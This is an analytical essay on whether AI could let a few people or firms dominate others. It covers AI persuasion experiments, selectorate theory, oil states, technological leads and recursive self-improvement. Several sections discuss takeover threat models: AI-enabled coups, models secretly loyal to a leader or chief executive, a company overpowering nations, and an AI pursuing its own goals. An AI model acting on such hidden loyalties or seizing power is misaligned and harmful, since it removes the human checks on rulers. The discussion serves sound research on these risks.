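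Pope Leo XIV also used the language of colonialism in a speech to Catholic legislators in August 2026. He said that innovation must not become a vehicle for "ideological or economic colonialism", and warned that poorer countries could become increasingly dependent on richer ones for technology (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). This worry differs from Couldry and Mejias's, because a country could stop foreign companies from taking its citizens' data and still depend on them for its AI models. His concern about "a subtle form of domination" when algorithms decide who is seen and who stays invisible is closer to Zuboff's. He asked the legislators for strong laws and independent oversight.

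### Whether AI can persuade a population

Advertisements are a crude way to influence people compared with AI models, which can reply to what each person says. There is now good evidence that AI models are more persuasive than humans, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

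The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. Many returned for a second experiment after coaching that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
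|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

None of the humans did better than the AI average by more than chance would explain. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

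The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false.

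Personal data seem to have mattered little here. The AI's instructions were to provide a lot of information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an earlier study of almost 77,000 people by some of the same researchers, found that training and prompting a model to persuade made more difference than tailoring its arguments to the individual. So the fear that AI can produce more arguments than anyone can check has more support than the usual fear that it will persuade people by using their personal data.

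This is still a long way from controlling a public. In September 2026, the researchers asked participants in the first three experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A lasting shift of two points could decide a close election, but a campaign would first have to get millions of voters to spend 15 minutes talking to its chatbot. Unlike most voters, these participants had signed up for paid research. Voters may also trust their friends more than a stranger, even one who offers 37 facts.

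If opposing campaigns can use equally persuasive AI, their efforts may largely cancel out, as much of their advertising already does. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AI could then become more powerful than either side, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. A company that let its model argue for lower taxes but not for higher ones would influence the debate even if every party had the same access to the model.

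The obstacles are smaller for a government that controls which chatbots its citizens can use. It could reach people through tools they already use for work and homework, repeat its message whenever the effect wore off, and block opposing views. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Nobody has tested how years of such conversations affect people's opinions, and a government that punishes dissent would have trouble finding out, because people who know which views are expected can tell the chatbot they agree.

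## Rule without the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers

A government that watches its people and shapes their opinions still needs other people to carry out its orders. In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, an essay from around 1550, the French law student Étienne de La Boétie asked how a single tyrant could oppress a million people. He answered that the tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so his subjects must supply the eyes that spy on them and the hands that beat them. He thought they could bring the tyrant down without attacking him, because he would fall like a statue without its pedestal if they stopped serving him.

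Refusing to obey would work if everyone did it at once, but a person who refuses alone goes to prison. La Boétie also explains why so few people want to refuse. Five or six favourites keep the tyrant in power and share his plunder. Six hundred people profit under those six, and six thousand under the six hundred, governing provinces or handling public money. Millions more have a small interest in the arrangement. La Boétie thinks this chain protects a tyrant better than palace guards do, and notes that the Roman emperors' archers killed more emperors than they saved.

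Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers depend on opinion. A Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Hume also argued that fear alone could not sustain a ruler's power. One man's physical strength is limited, so he can frighten a nation only if some people already obey him for another reason, such as a belief that he has a right to rule. In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume added that people are so nearly equal in strength that only their own consent could first have put them under any authority.

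Hume's assumption of near-equality resembles Hobbes's point that even the weakest can kill the strongest. Hobbes also thought people's minds were roughly equal, except in science, which he said very few people have, and only in a few subjects. In 1651 a scientist was no harder to kill than anyone else, but machines that fight could give people with more scientific knowledge more force as well.

Two failed coups give these writers some support. In March 1920 right-wing soldiers occupied Berlin, and the German government fled. Wolfgang Kapp, the plotters' chancellor, had enough soldiers, but workers held a general strike, senior officials ignored his orders, and the central bank wouldn't give him money. He gave up within five days. In August 1991 officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

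Refusal can also fail, because a ruler only needs enough people to obey. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government imprisoned him, and troops under other commanders cleared the streets, killing hundreds of people or more. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) that mass campaigns succeeded more often when part of the security forces changed sides, though soldiers may also change sides because they see that a government is losing.

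If machines did the fighting, the paperwork and the productive work, a ruler would no longer have to convince, bribe or frighten the people who do these jobs now. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes his cousin, an official can leak a plan, and a worker can strike. With machines, the ruler could also use far more force than his own body allows without relying on other people, so he might be able to govern by fear even if nobody believed in his right to rule. Rousseau's claim that the strongest can't stay master by strength alone would then be false. This would require machines that obey the ruler and need few other people to keep them working.

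### What a supporter costs

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists worked out how much a ruler must give in return for support. They call everyone who might have a say in choosing the leader the selectorate, and the people whose support keeps the leader in office the winning coalition. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2019), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, gives examples. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition its central committee. In a democracy, the selectorate is the adult citizens and the winning coalition is a majority of voters.

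Suppose a ruler has a budget, R, of $100 million and needs a coalition, W, of 1,000 people drawn from a selectorate, S, of 10,000. A challenger offers to spend the whole budget on his own coalition, so each member would get R/W, or $100,000. But he could choose any 1,000 of the 10,000, so a supporter who defects to him has a W/S, or one in ten, chance of a place. The defector can therefore expect W/S × R/W, which equals R/S, or $10,000. If the ruler pays each of her supporters that much, she keeps them all at a cost of W × R/S, or $10 million, and has $90 million left.

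If machines allowed her to rule with only 10 supporters, a place in the challenger's coalition would be worth $10 million, but a defector would have only a one in a thousand chance of getting one, so his expected payoff would still be $10,000. The ruler would therefore still have to pay each supporter $10,000. Her total payments would fall from $10 million to $100,000 only because she would have fewer supporters.

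This simplified version leaves out public goods, such as clean water or safe streets, which also benefit people outside the coalition. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, leaders who depend on many people would have to spread private rewards too thinly, so they compete by offering public goods instead. In the fuller model in *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, the leader provides public goods in proportion to the size of the coalition, so a leader who cut the coalition by 99% would also cut public goods by 99%. The exact proportion depends on the model's assumptions about how people value money and public goods, but the model shows why people who were never in the coalition should care about its size.

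The simplification also covers only one period and ignores personal ties and revolt. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) adds later periods, personal ties and revolt. In its model, a challenger can reward defectors at once, but once he is secure he keeps the people he likes best. Each member of the selectorate has only a W/S chance of being among them, where W is the size of the winning coalition and S the size of the selectorate. When the coalition is small and the selectorate is large, supporters stay loyal to their leader because they would probably lose their place under anyone else.

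People outside the coalition can rebel in this model. Free speech and freedom of assembly make a rebellion more likely to succeed, so a ruler who fears one must choose between suppressing these freedoms and giving people enough to keep them from rebelling. If automated forces could defeat any rebellion, however well organised, the ruler would have less reason to give people anything.

Selectorate theory counts only the people whose support is essential, so it includes the general but not his soldiers. He is essential because thousands of soldiers obey him. If machines replaced the soldiers and took orders directly from the ruler, the general would lose his importance, and so would many of the people in La Boétie's chain.

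The evidence for the theory is less clear than its arithmetic. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that democratic leaders keep their jobs only about half as long as autocrats, while people in democracies live about 14 years longer than people in despotic societies. Differences in wealth could explain part of the gap in life expectancy. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, object that the statistical technique behind the 2003 book suffers from omitted variable bias, so effects attributed to coalition size may come from something the analysis left out. The theory still gives a good reason for a ruler to want to depend on fewer people, but it doesn't reliably predict how much worse off everyone else would be.

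### A coup, a curse and a slow loss of control

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, such as politicians, military officers or company executives, could use AI to seize power. Even dictators have needed help from other people, who could refuse. The danger arises if AI systems can replace these helpers and are loyal to particular leaders rather than to the law. A head of state might openly demand such loyalty from the army's AI systems, or someone might secretly build it into a model that many institutions use. The danger also grows if one group has much more capable AI than anyone else.

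*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise treats a takeover by the people who control superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) as a separate danger from a takeover by AI itself. It argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, while people and institutions would still make decisions at today's pace. Courts and parliaments could then have little time to notice that a group had become able to rule without them.

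Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares AI to oil, which can make a government rich without making it depend on its citizens' work. States and companies now invest in people partly because people's work brings in revenue. If AI does the work more cheaply, Drago and Laine argue, those in power will have less reason to keep everyone else healthy, educated or content, even if no one plots to seize power.

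Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model divides a government's revenue into taxes, which rise when citizens are healthy, informed and free to move, and "free resources" such as oil income and foreign aid, which don't depend on citizens' work. Suppose schools cost a government $1 billion a year, and each of 10 million workers pays $200 more in tax a year because of them. The schools bring in $2 billion, so even a selfish ruler keeps them open. If AI takes over the work of nine million of these workers, the schools bring in only $200 million, and the ruler loses money on them.

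But governments also spend on people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend more on their pensions than on schools, largely because pensioners vote. So elections can protect people who have no economic leverage. Drago and Laine's argument depends on whether elections would keep working if most voters had no such leverage. Pensioners today have working children and neighbours who could strike if a government cancelled an election, but in a fully automated economy strikes would have no effect.

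*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could gradually lose influence to AI, perhaps without any human ruler benefiting. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they can't run without people. Suppose a bank lets AI decide who gets loans because its competitors have cut costs that way, a ministry uses AI to draft laws because the drafts are better, and voters ask AI which party to support. Each decision may be sensible, but together they leave fewer people able to notice or correct a bad result. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to use influence in another, for example when companies that employ nobody fund the campaigns of politicians who write the labour laws.

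| | AI-enabled coup | Intelligence curse | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings it about | A small group that wants power | Governments and companies pursuing their own interests | Nobody in particular |
| Whom AI must replace | People whose refusal could stop a coup | Most workers and taxpayers | People in most roles in the economy, government and culture |
| How long it takes | Possibly days, once the AI exists | Years or decades | Years or decades |
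| Who rules afterwards | The plotters | Whoever owns or taxes the AI | Perhaps no human being |

These differences affect what would prevent each outcome. Ensuring that no military system is secretly loyal to a general would make a coup harder, but it would not help workers whom nobody needs to employ. A coup or an intelligence curse would leave someone dominating everyone else, whereas gradual disempowerment might leave people just as helpless without anyone dominating them.

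Gradual disempowerment is also the hardest of the three to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that people could permanently lose control over their future without a sudden disaster, and even while remaining prosperous. But they point out that delegating decisions isn't enough to cause this, since people may keep the right to overrule a system, a way to replace it, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The bank in the example could go back to human loan officers, at a cost. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a bank that did so alone would lose customers to its competitors. Governments have dealt with that problem before by imposing the same rules on all banks, but that remedy would depend on the government still answering to people.

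### What oil states show

The oil states offer a partial test of Drago and Laine's argument, because oil brings in a lot of money for relatively little labour. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other factors. He suggested that oil revenue lets governments keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say, and that it pays for police and soldiers. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that, when threatened with revolution, governments with such revenue cut public goods and became more authoritarian, while those without it provided more public goods and became more democratic.

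Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this view in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing countries can be misleading, because a country with a lot of oil might have been a dictatorship anyway. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before it had an oil industry. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800, to see whether a country became less democratic as it came to rely more on oil and minerals. In general it didn't, and in some of their results greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

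Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect of oil had changed. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and kept far more of the money. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely after about 1980. A single average over two centuries had hidden this effect.

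In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes also looked at changes within countries, but found that oil helped dictatorships survive mainly by protecting them from rival autocrats. Oil income was associated with higher military spending, which may have kept officers from attempting coups. This fits selectorate theory well, since the money seems to have gone to the people whose support the ruler needed most.

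Together, these studies suggest that oil has helped existing dictatorships survive since the 1970s. They provide less evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Venezuela did lose its democracy while depending on oil, but only after about forty years of elected governments. Drago and Laine's comparison is therefore more worrying for people who already live under a dictatorship than for people in established democracies.

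If Andersen and Ross are right, it also matters which government can tax the profits. An AI company's profits belong to its shareholders, so a government has to tax them before they can replace its citizens' income tax. The US government could tax American developers. A country that uses foreign AI might lose the taxes its workers paid without being able to tax the company that replaced those workers. Its government would be poorer and might depend more on the company's home government than on its own citizens.

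Oil states still need soldiers and workers. The last Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues and one of the largest armies in the region. In the autumn of 1978, oil workers went on strike and cut production from almost six million barrels a day to a small fraction of that. The following February, after many soldiers had deserted, the army declared itself neutral and the monarchy fell. Fear of revolt can also make an oil-rich ruler generous. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits.

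A ruler with oil revenue still needs workers to pump the oil and soldiers to guard the palace. AI that could do both jobs would remove the pressures this need creates, so its effect could be much stronger than anything in the oil data. But those data are weak evidence for such an effect, because no oil state has ever been able to replace its soldiers.

### Who repairs the machines

Automated forces need people to maintain, supply and program them, and these people could refuse to cooperate, just as soldiers can. There would be fewer of them, but according to selectorate theory, their loyalty wouldn't necessarily be cheap. Suppose the ruler with $100 million needs 10 engineers and only 20 people in the country understand the system. The selectorate is then 20 people, so a defector can expect R/S, or $5 million. Keeping all 10 engineers costs $50 million, which is half the budget and five times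 the cost of keeping 1,000 supporters from a pool of 10,000. The engineers' position would resemble that of the Roman emperors' archers. Automation makes ruling cheap only if the remaining people are easy to replace or AI can do their work too.

Foreign suppliers could also refuse to sell chips, and a country that imports its chips couldn't replace them. This would matter more to a ruler who wanted to stay in power for decades than to plotters who needed their machines for a week. Once the plotters controlled the country, they would have time to train new engineers or make a deal with a supplier.

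AI systems might refuse too. Developers already train models to turn down some requests, and Anthropic kept its restrictions on Claude even under pressure from the Pentagon. A model that refused to help overthrow a constitution would act as a check, much as the KGB officers did in 1991. But soldiers decide individually, whereas copies of a model tend to behave alike. The Chinese government could replace Xu with a more obedient general, but if every drone ran the same model and that model refused, switching drones wouldn't help. If the model obeyed, no unit would hold back. The people able to retrain the model would then decide whether the check existed.

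The automated systems might also fail or act in ways nobody intended. A ruler who had dismissed his human guards would then have no one to protect him, and he might not understand the systems well enough to foresee the failure. A cautious dictator might therefore keep some human soldiers to watch the machines, but those soldiers could refuse to protect him. If a reckless dictator relied on the machines alone and they failed, his subjects would suffer too.

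Citizens can use AI too. It could help them find allies, expose false propaganda and plan a strike, and an open-weight model would let them do this without a company's permission. This would make it easier for people to refuse together, as La Boétie's remedy requires, but it wouldn't ensure that their refusal hurt the ruler. If machines had pumped Iran's oil in 1978, the strike would have failed however well it was organised. AI is therefore most useful to citizens while the ruler still needs them.

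### How much is automated now

Rulers still need many people. Ukraine has fought the most heavily automated war so far and made some two million drones in 2024. In December 2024, one of its brigades reported an attack near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones. But people planned that attack and steered the machines, and others built and repaired them. President Volodymyr Zelensky put Ukraine's forces at 880,000 in January 2025, and commanders were still short of infantry. Holding a city against unarmed civilians would take less than fighting the Russian army, but someone would still have to search houses, guard prisoners and keep the electricity running.

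Office work is closer to being automated than physical work, and a ministry could probably do much of its paperwork with fewer officials. But personal income taxes and social security contributions still provide about half of all tax revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so their governments would lose a large part of their budgets if most people stopped working. In Kuwait, by contrast, oil provides most of the government's revenue.

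A coup would require much less automation than an intelligence curse, because the plotters would need to replace only the people who would otherwise stop them. Suppose it takes 10,000 soldiers to hold a capital, but only 5,000 in the whole army are willing to fire on a crowd, so the coup fails. If drones and software let each willing soldier do the work of two, those 5,000 would be enough, even with a person still controlling every machine.

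## How long a technological lead lasts

Automated forces would protect a ruler only as long as nobody else had better ones. The leading AI developers are only months apart, and even four years of nuclear monopoly did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union. But a lead of a few months could still matter, depending on how much the technology improves in that time.

### What three months are worth

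Suppose two developers make the same progress, but one is always three months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 2^(3/12), or 1.19 times, as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 2^3, or 8 times, as capable. The ratio stays the same as long as the doubling time does, and grows only if the doubling time shortens.

A simple formula for accelerating progress is x = 1/(T−t), where x is AI capability, t is the time in months and T is a fixed date. Under this formula, AI's percentage growth rises as it becomes more capable. A follower three months behind has a capability of 1/(T−t+3), so the leader is (T−t+3)/(T−t) times as capable.

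| How capability grows | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 1.19 |
| Doubles every seven months | 1.35 |
| Doubles every four months | 1.68 |
| Doubles every month | 8 |
| x = 1/(T−t), twelve months before T | 1.25 |
| x = 1/(T−t), one month before T | 4 |
| x = 1/(T−t), one week before T | about 14 |

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that this length has doubled every four to seven months. On this measure, a developer with a three-month lead could therefore expect its model to handle tasks between a third and two-thirds longer than its rival's.

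The formula for accelerating progress can't be literally true, because it makes capability infinite at T, while real AI systems have limited chips and electricity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the same kind of curve to two thousand years of world population data. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion, because its growth began to slow about a decade after they published. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that we can't infer a law of growth from a feedback loop alone.

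A lead can widen even if both economies always remain finite. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of two economies that grow as e^(t²), one of them a single unit of time ahead. The leader's economy is about 20 times as large at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2.

The follower in these examples is still only three months behind, however large the ratio becomes. If progress then stopped at some natural limit, the follower would reach it three months after the leader and the gap would disappear. A leader who is fourteen times as capable therefore has very little time to do something lasting with the advantage. The ratio also doesn't measure the leader's power over others, because a model that writes software eight times as well doesn't improve its owner's ability to occupy a city by the same factor.

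### What a decisive lead would require

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. He noted that the second country to acquire an important technology has usually been between a few months and a few years behind the first. Several projects would probably make the transition together if AI took decades to go from human level to far beyond it, but if it took days, the first project would probably finish before the second had started.

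Bostrom's argument holds only if the transition takes less time than the followers' delay, and followers cannot copy the leader or interfere during that time. Great intelligence must also be enough to defeat armies, which nobody has tested. He thought the people in charge of such a project might still hold back, because they could be content with what they had, distrust one another or doubt that they would succeed. He expected fewer of these reasons to restrain an AI pursuing its own goals.

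*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a slower route that doesn't require military victory. It estimates that making a century of technological progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. In its conservative scenario, developers can no longer increase the compute used for training, but AI research effort still grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. This leaves a lot of room for error, though laboratories would still have to wait for experiments and drug trials.

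Robots would then have to build factories from the new designs. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and can do the job of a worker who earns $50,000 a year. If it works five times as many hours, it does $250,000 worth of work a year, and after $25,000 in running costs it pays for itself in less than six months. Its owner could use the income to buy more robots, which would earn more income. Current robots are too clumsy to do this, and the same source compares their general dexterity to that of an extremely drunk person.

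A country or company that developed advanced AI first could buy up rare minerals and power sites, build solar farms on the high seas, file huge numbers of patents, or claim resources in space. It could come to dominate everyone else without attacking them or even making them poorer. This argument holds only if AI replaces researchers, robots replace most manual workers, and other governments respect the leader's claims. A state with a navy might refuse to recognise a rival's solar farm in international waters.

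In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that a single company could do so. She expects people to need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Developers already use AI to fix software flaws because attackers can use AI to find them. If a company is a few months ahead when AI becomes as good as people at AI research, and progress then speeds up enormously, rivals' models may be unable to defend against that company's model. Using Claude as her example, Cotra writes that people might then have to rely entirely on the model to protect themselves from it.

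The army and police would then have to run on this company's model, which might secretly obey its chief executive. The company could instead keep the model to itself and use it to develop weapons. Cotra suggests rules on who may use a company's internal models and whom the models must obey.

Her argument, like Bostrom's, depends on a sudden acceleration. It assumes that AI attacks can't be stopped without equally good AI, which seems more likely for hacking than for physical attacks, although a disconnected computer is safe from remote hackers. It also requires the government to let the company keep control until it is too late to intervene. The US government took Anthropic's newest model off the market in a day, and it could send soldiers to a data centre. Linch, a commenter on her essay, thinks partial or full nationalisation is more likely. That would stop the company from overpowering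 the government, but the government would then hold the company's lead.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

All three arguments rely on AI making AI research faster. The important question is whether this feedback would keep progress accelerating even if developers hired no more people and bought no more chips. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, better research tools may only keep progress from slowing.

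In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated how much better AI models would have to speed up AI research for the feedback to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. From past models, they estimated that a developer needs roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency to gain one point, where higher efficiency means getting the same result from less training compute. They also assumed that research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been tripling every year, so 15% more effort brings about 15% more efficiency. The feedback therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

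In the most favourable evidence Cunningham and colleagues found, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude had made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and had no clear effect on productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. A gain of 15% a point would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam was more sceptical, estimating in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger.

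The 15% threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year, but they also list one of tenfold. With the higher figure, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But they think the engineers almost certainly overestimated how much Claude helped them.

Tadepalli's paper, from late October, separates AI's contribution to research into the share of research tasks it can do and how much of this work each chip can do. If AI only became more efficient, a developer could run a vast number of copies but would still have to wait for people to do whatever AI couldn't. Tadepalli points out that no number of first-year students would add up to one outstanding researcher. If AI only learned to do more kinds of task, the developer would have to spread the same chips across all of them.

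An explosion needs both the range of tasks and efficiency to improve fast enough. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, where a return above 1 means that doubling research effort more than doubles the result. But the plausible values run from 0.60 to 8.22 for the range of tasks and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, ranging from 0% in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. He leaves out the chips that developers need for training and experiments, and including them would probably make an explosion less likely.

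The best direct evidence on how much AI speeds up AI development comes from METR, whose researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They found that the company's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, but found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no publicly known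 AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its successor.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall estimate for well-defined tasks ranges widely, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed. The tests cover work that is easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning.

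In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That gain would meet Cunningham and colleagues' 15% condition only if the model scored no more than about 17 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may also still spend most of the week waiting for an experiment to finish.

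A doubling in the speed of progress also doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of research much more than others, which would produce "growth spurts". Suppose training a model takes ten days of computing and ten days of preparing data. If AI makes the computing a hundred times faster, the job still takes more than ten days, and speeding up the computing further would save very little time. Some parts also have natural limits. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

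If Anthropic and its rivals have all doubled their speed, a three-month lead now gives the same capability advantage as a six-month lead did a year ago. With capability doubling every six months instead of every twelve, a leader three months ahead is 1.41 times as capable as its rivals, up from 1.19 times. The change is noticeable but far smaller than the eightfold advantage that monthly doubling would give. If Anthropic alone has sped up, its lead in time will also grow.

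### How quickly rivals catch up

So far, no company has stayed ahead for long. Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains the capabilities index, counted 17 changes of leader from February 2024 to June 2026, about one every seven weeks. It also found that in 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. Cotra accepts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for about two years.

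Some of these changes probably reflect release dates. If two equally good companies each release a new model every four months, but in different months, they will take turns in first place. Companies also have models that they haven't released, so a company that is second in the public rankings could have the best model. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's acceleration shows up clearly only when these internal models are included.

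The rankings are better evidence against domination by one company than against domination by a few, or by a government that can give orders to all of them. Open-weight models offer the tax office more protection. If they are also four months behind on METR's measure, they can handle tasks about half to two-thirds as long as the best models can, which is probably good enough for checking tax returns. If capability began to double every month, a four-month lag would put them behind by a factor of sixteen.

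A country that catches up with a rival on AI tests may still have less power, because the tests don't measure how many copies of a model its owner can run. Suppose two countries have equally good models, but one has enough chips to run a million copies and the other has enough for ten thousand. Their models get the same score, but the first country can search a hundred times as much software for flaws and monitor a hundred times as many conversations. The supply of chips is much more concentrated than the supply of models, so this difference could last longer than a lead in model quality.

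A shortage of chips also makes it harder to overtake the leader. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 to train the models it released and 90% for experiments. A rival who copies a released model doesn't have to repeat those experiments, but still needs chips to find the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that many improvements to algorithms work best at large scale, so a small developer that learns a leader's method may gain little from it.

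This matters less for countries that mainly want to use AI. If Ding's theory is right, a country can grow richer than its rivals by spreading a slightly worse technology widely. A government that wants to avoid domination by a provider needs only an alternative good enough for its own work. It needs as many chips as the leader only if it has to withstand the leader's attacks or wants to attack someone.

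### Copying, alliances and sabotage

Followers often catch up by copying. Researchers change jobs and take ideas with them, and spies can steal a model's parameters. A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Distillation can't, however, give a follower abilities that the leader hasn't released.

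Companies in the lead respond with secrecy. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, secrecy slows down a dangerous race. It also helps Anthropic stay ahead, and the public can't tell how much each reason influenced the decision.

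Weaker rivals can also join forces. France and West Germany founded Airbus in 1970, when American companies dominated the market for airliners, and other European countries joined later. Airbus overtook Boeing in 2003, after decades of government support. An alliance against an AI leader could start with money, engineers and, in Europe's case, ASML's machines. But Airbus needed thirty-three years, which would be far too long if the AI leader's advantage doubled every few months.

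A state that can't catch up might try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that great powers already deter each other from seeking dominance in AI. A state that saw a rival close to achieving it could secretly corrupt the rival's training runs, hack its data centres or, in the end, bomb them. Since every great power can expect this, none should gain much by racing for a monopoly. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

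Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, doubted in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the nuclear analogy holds and that such attacks would reliably work without causing a wider war. Earlier attempts to stop a technology by force have had mixed results. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Saddam Hussein then began a larger and more secret programme to build nuclear weapons.

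It is also hard to know when to attack. Satellites can show a foreign government how many data centres a rival is building, but not how good its algorithms are. METR had Anthropic's permission, confidential data and interviews with staff, and it still couldn't say whether the company was progressing 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less. Its government might attack a rival that was no threat, or wait until the rival could no longer be stopped.

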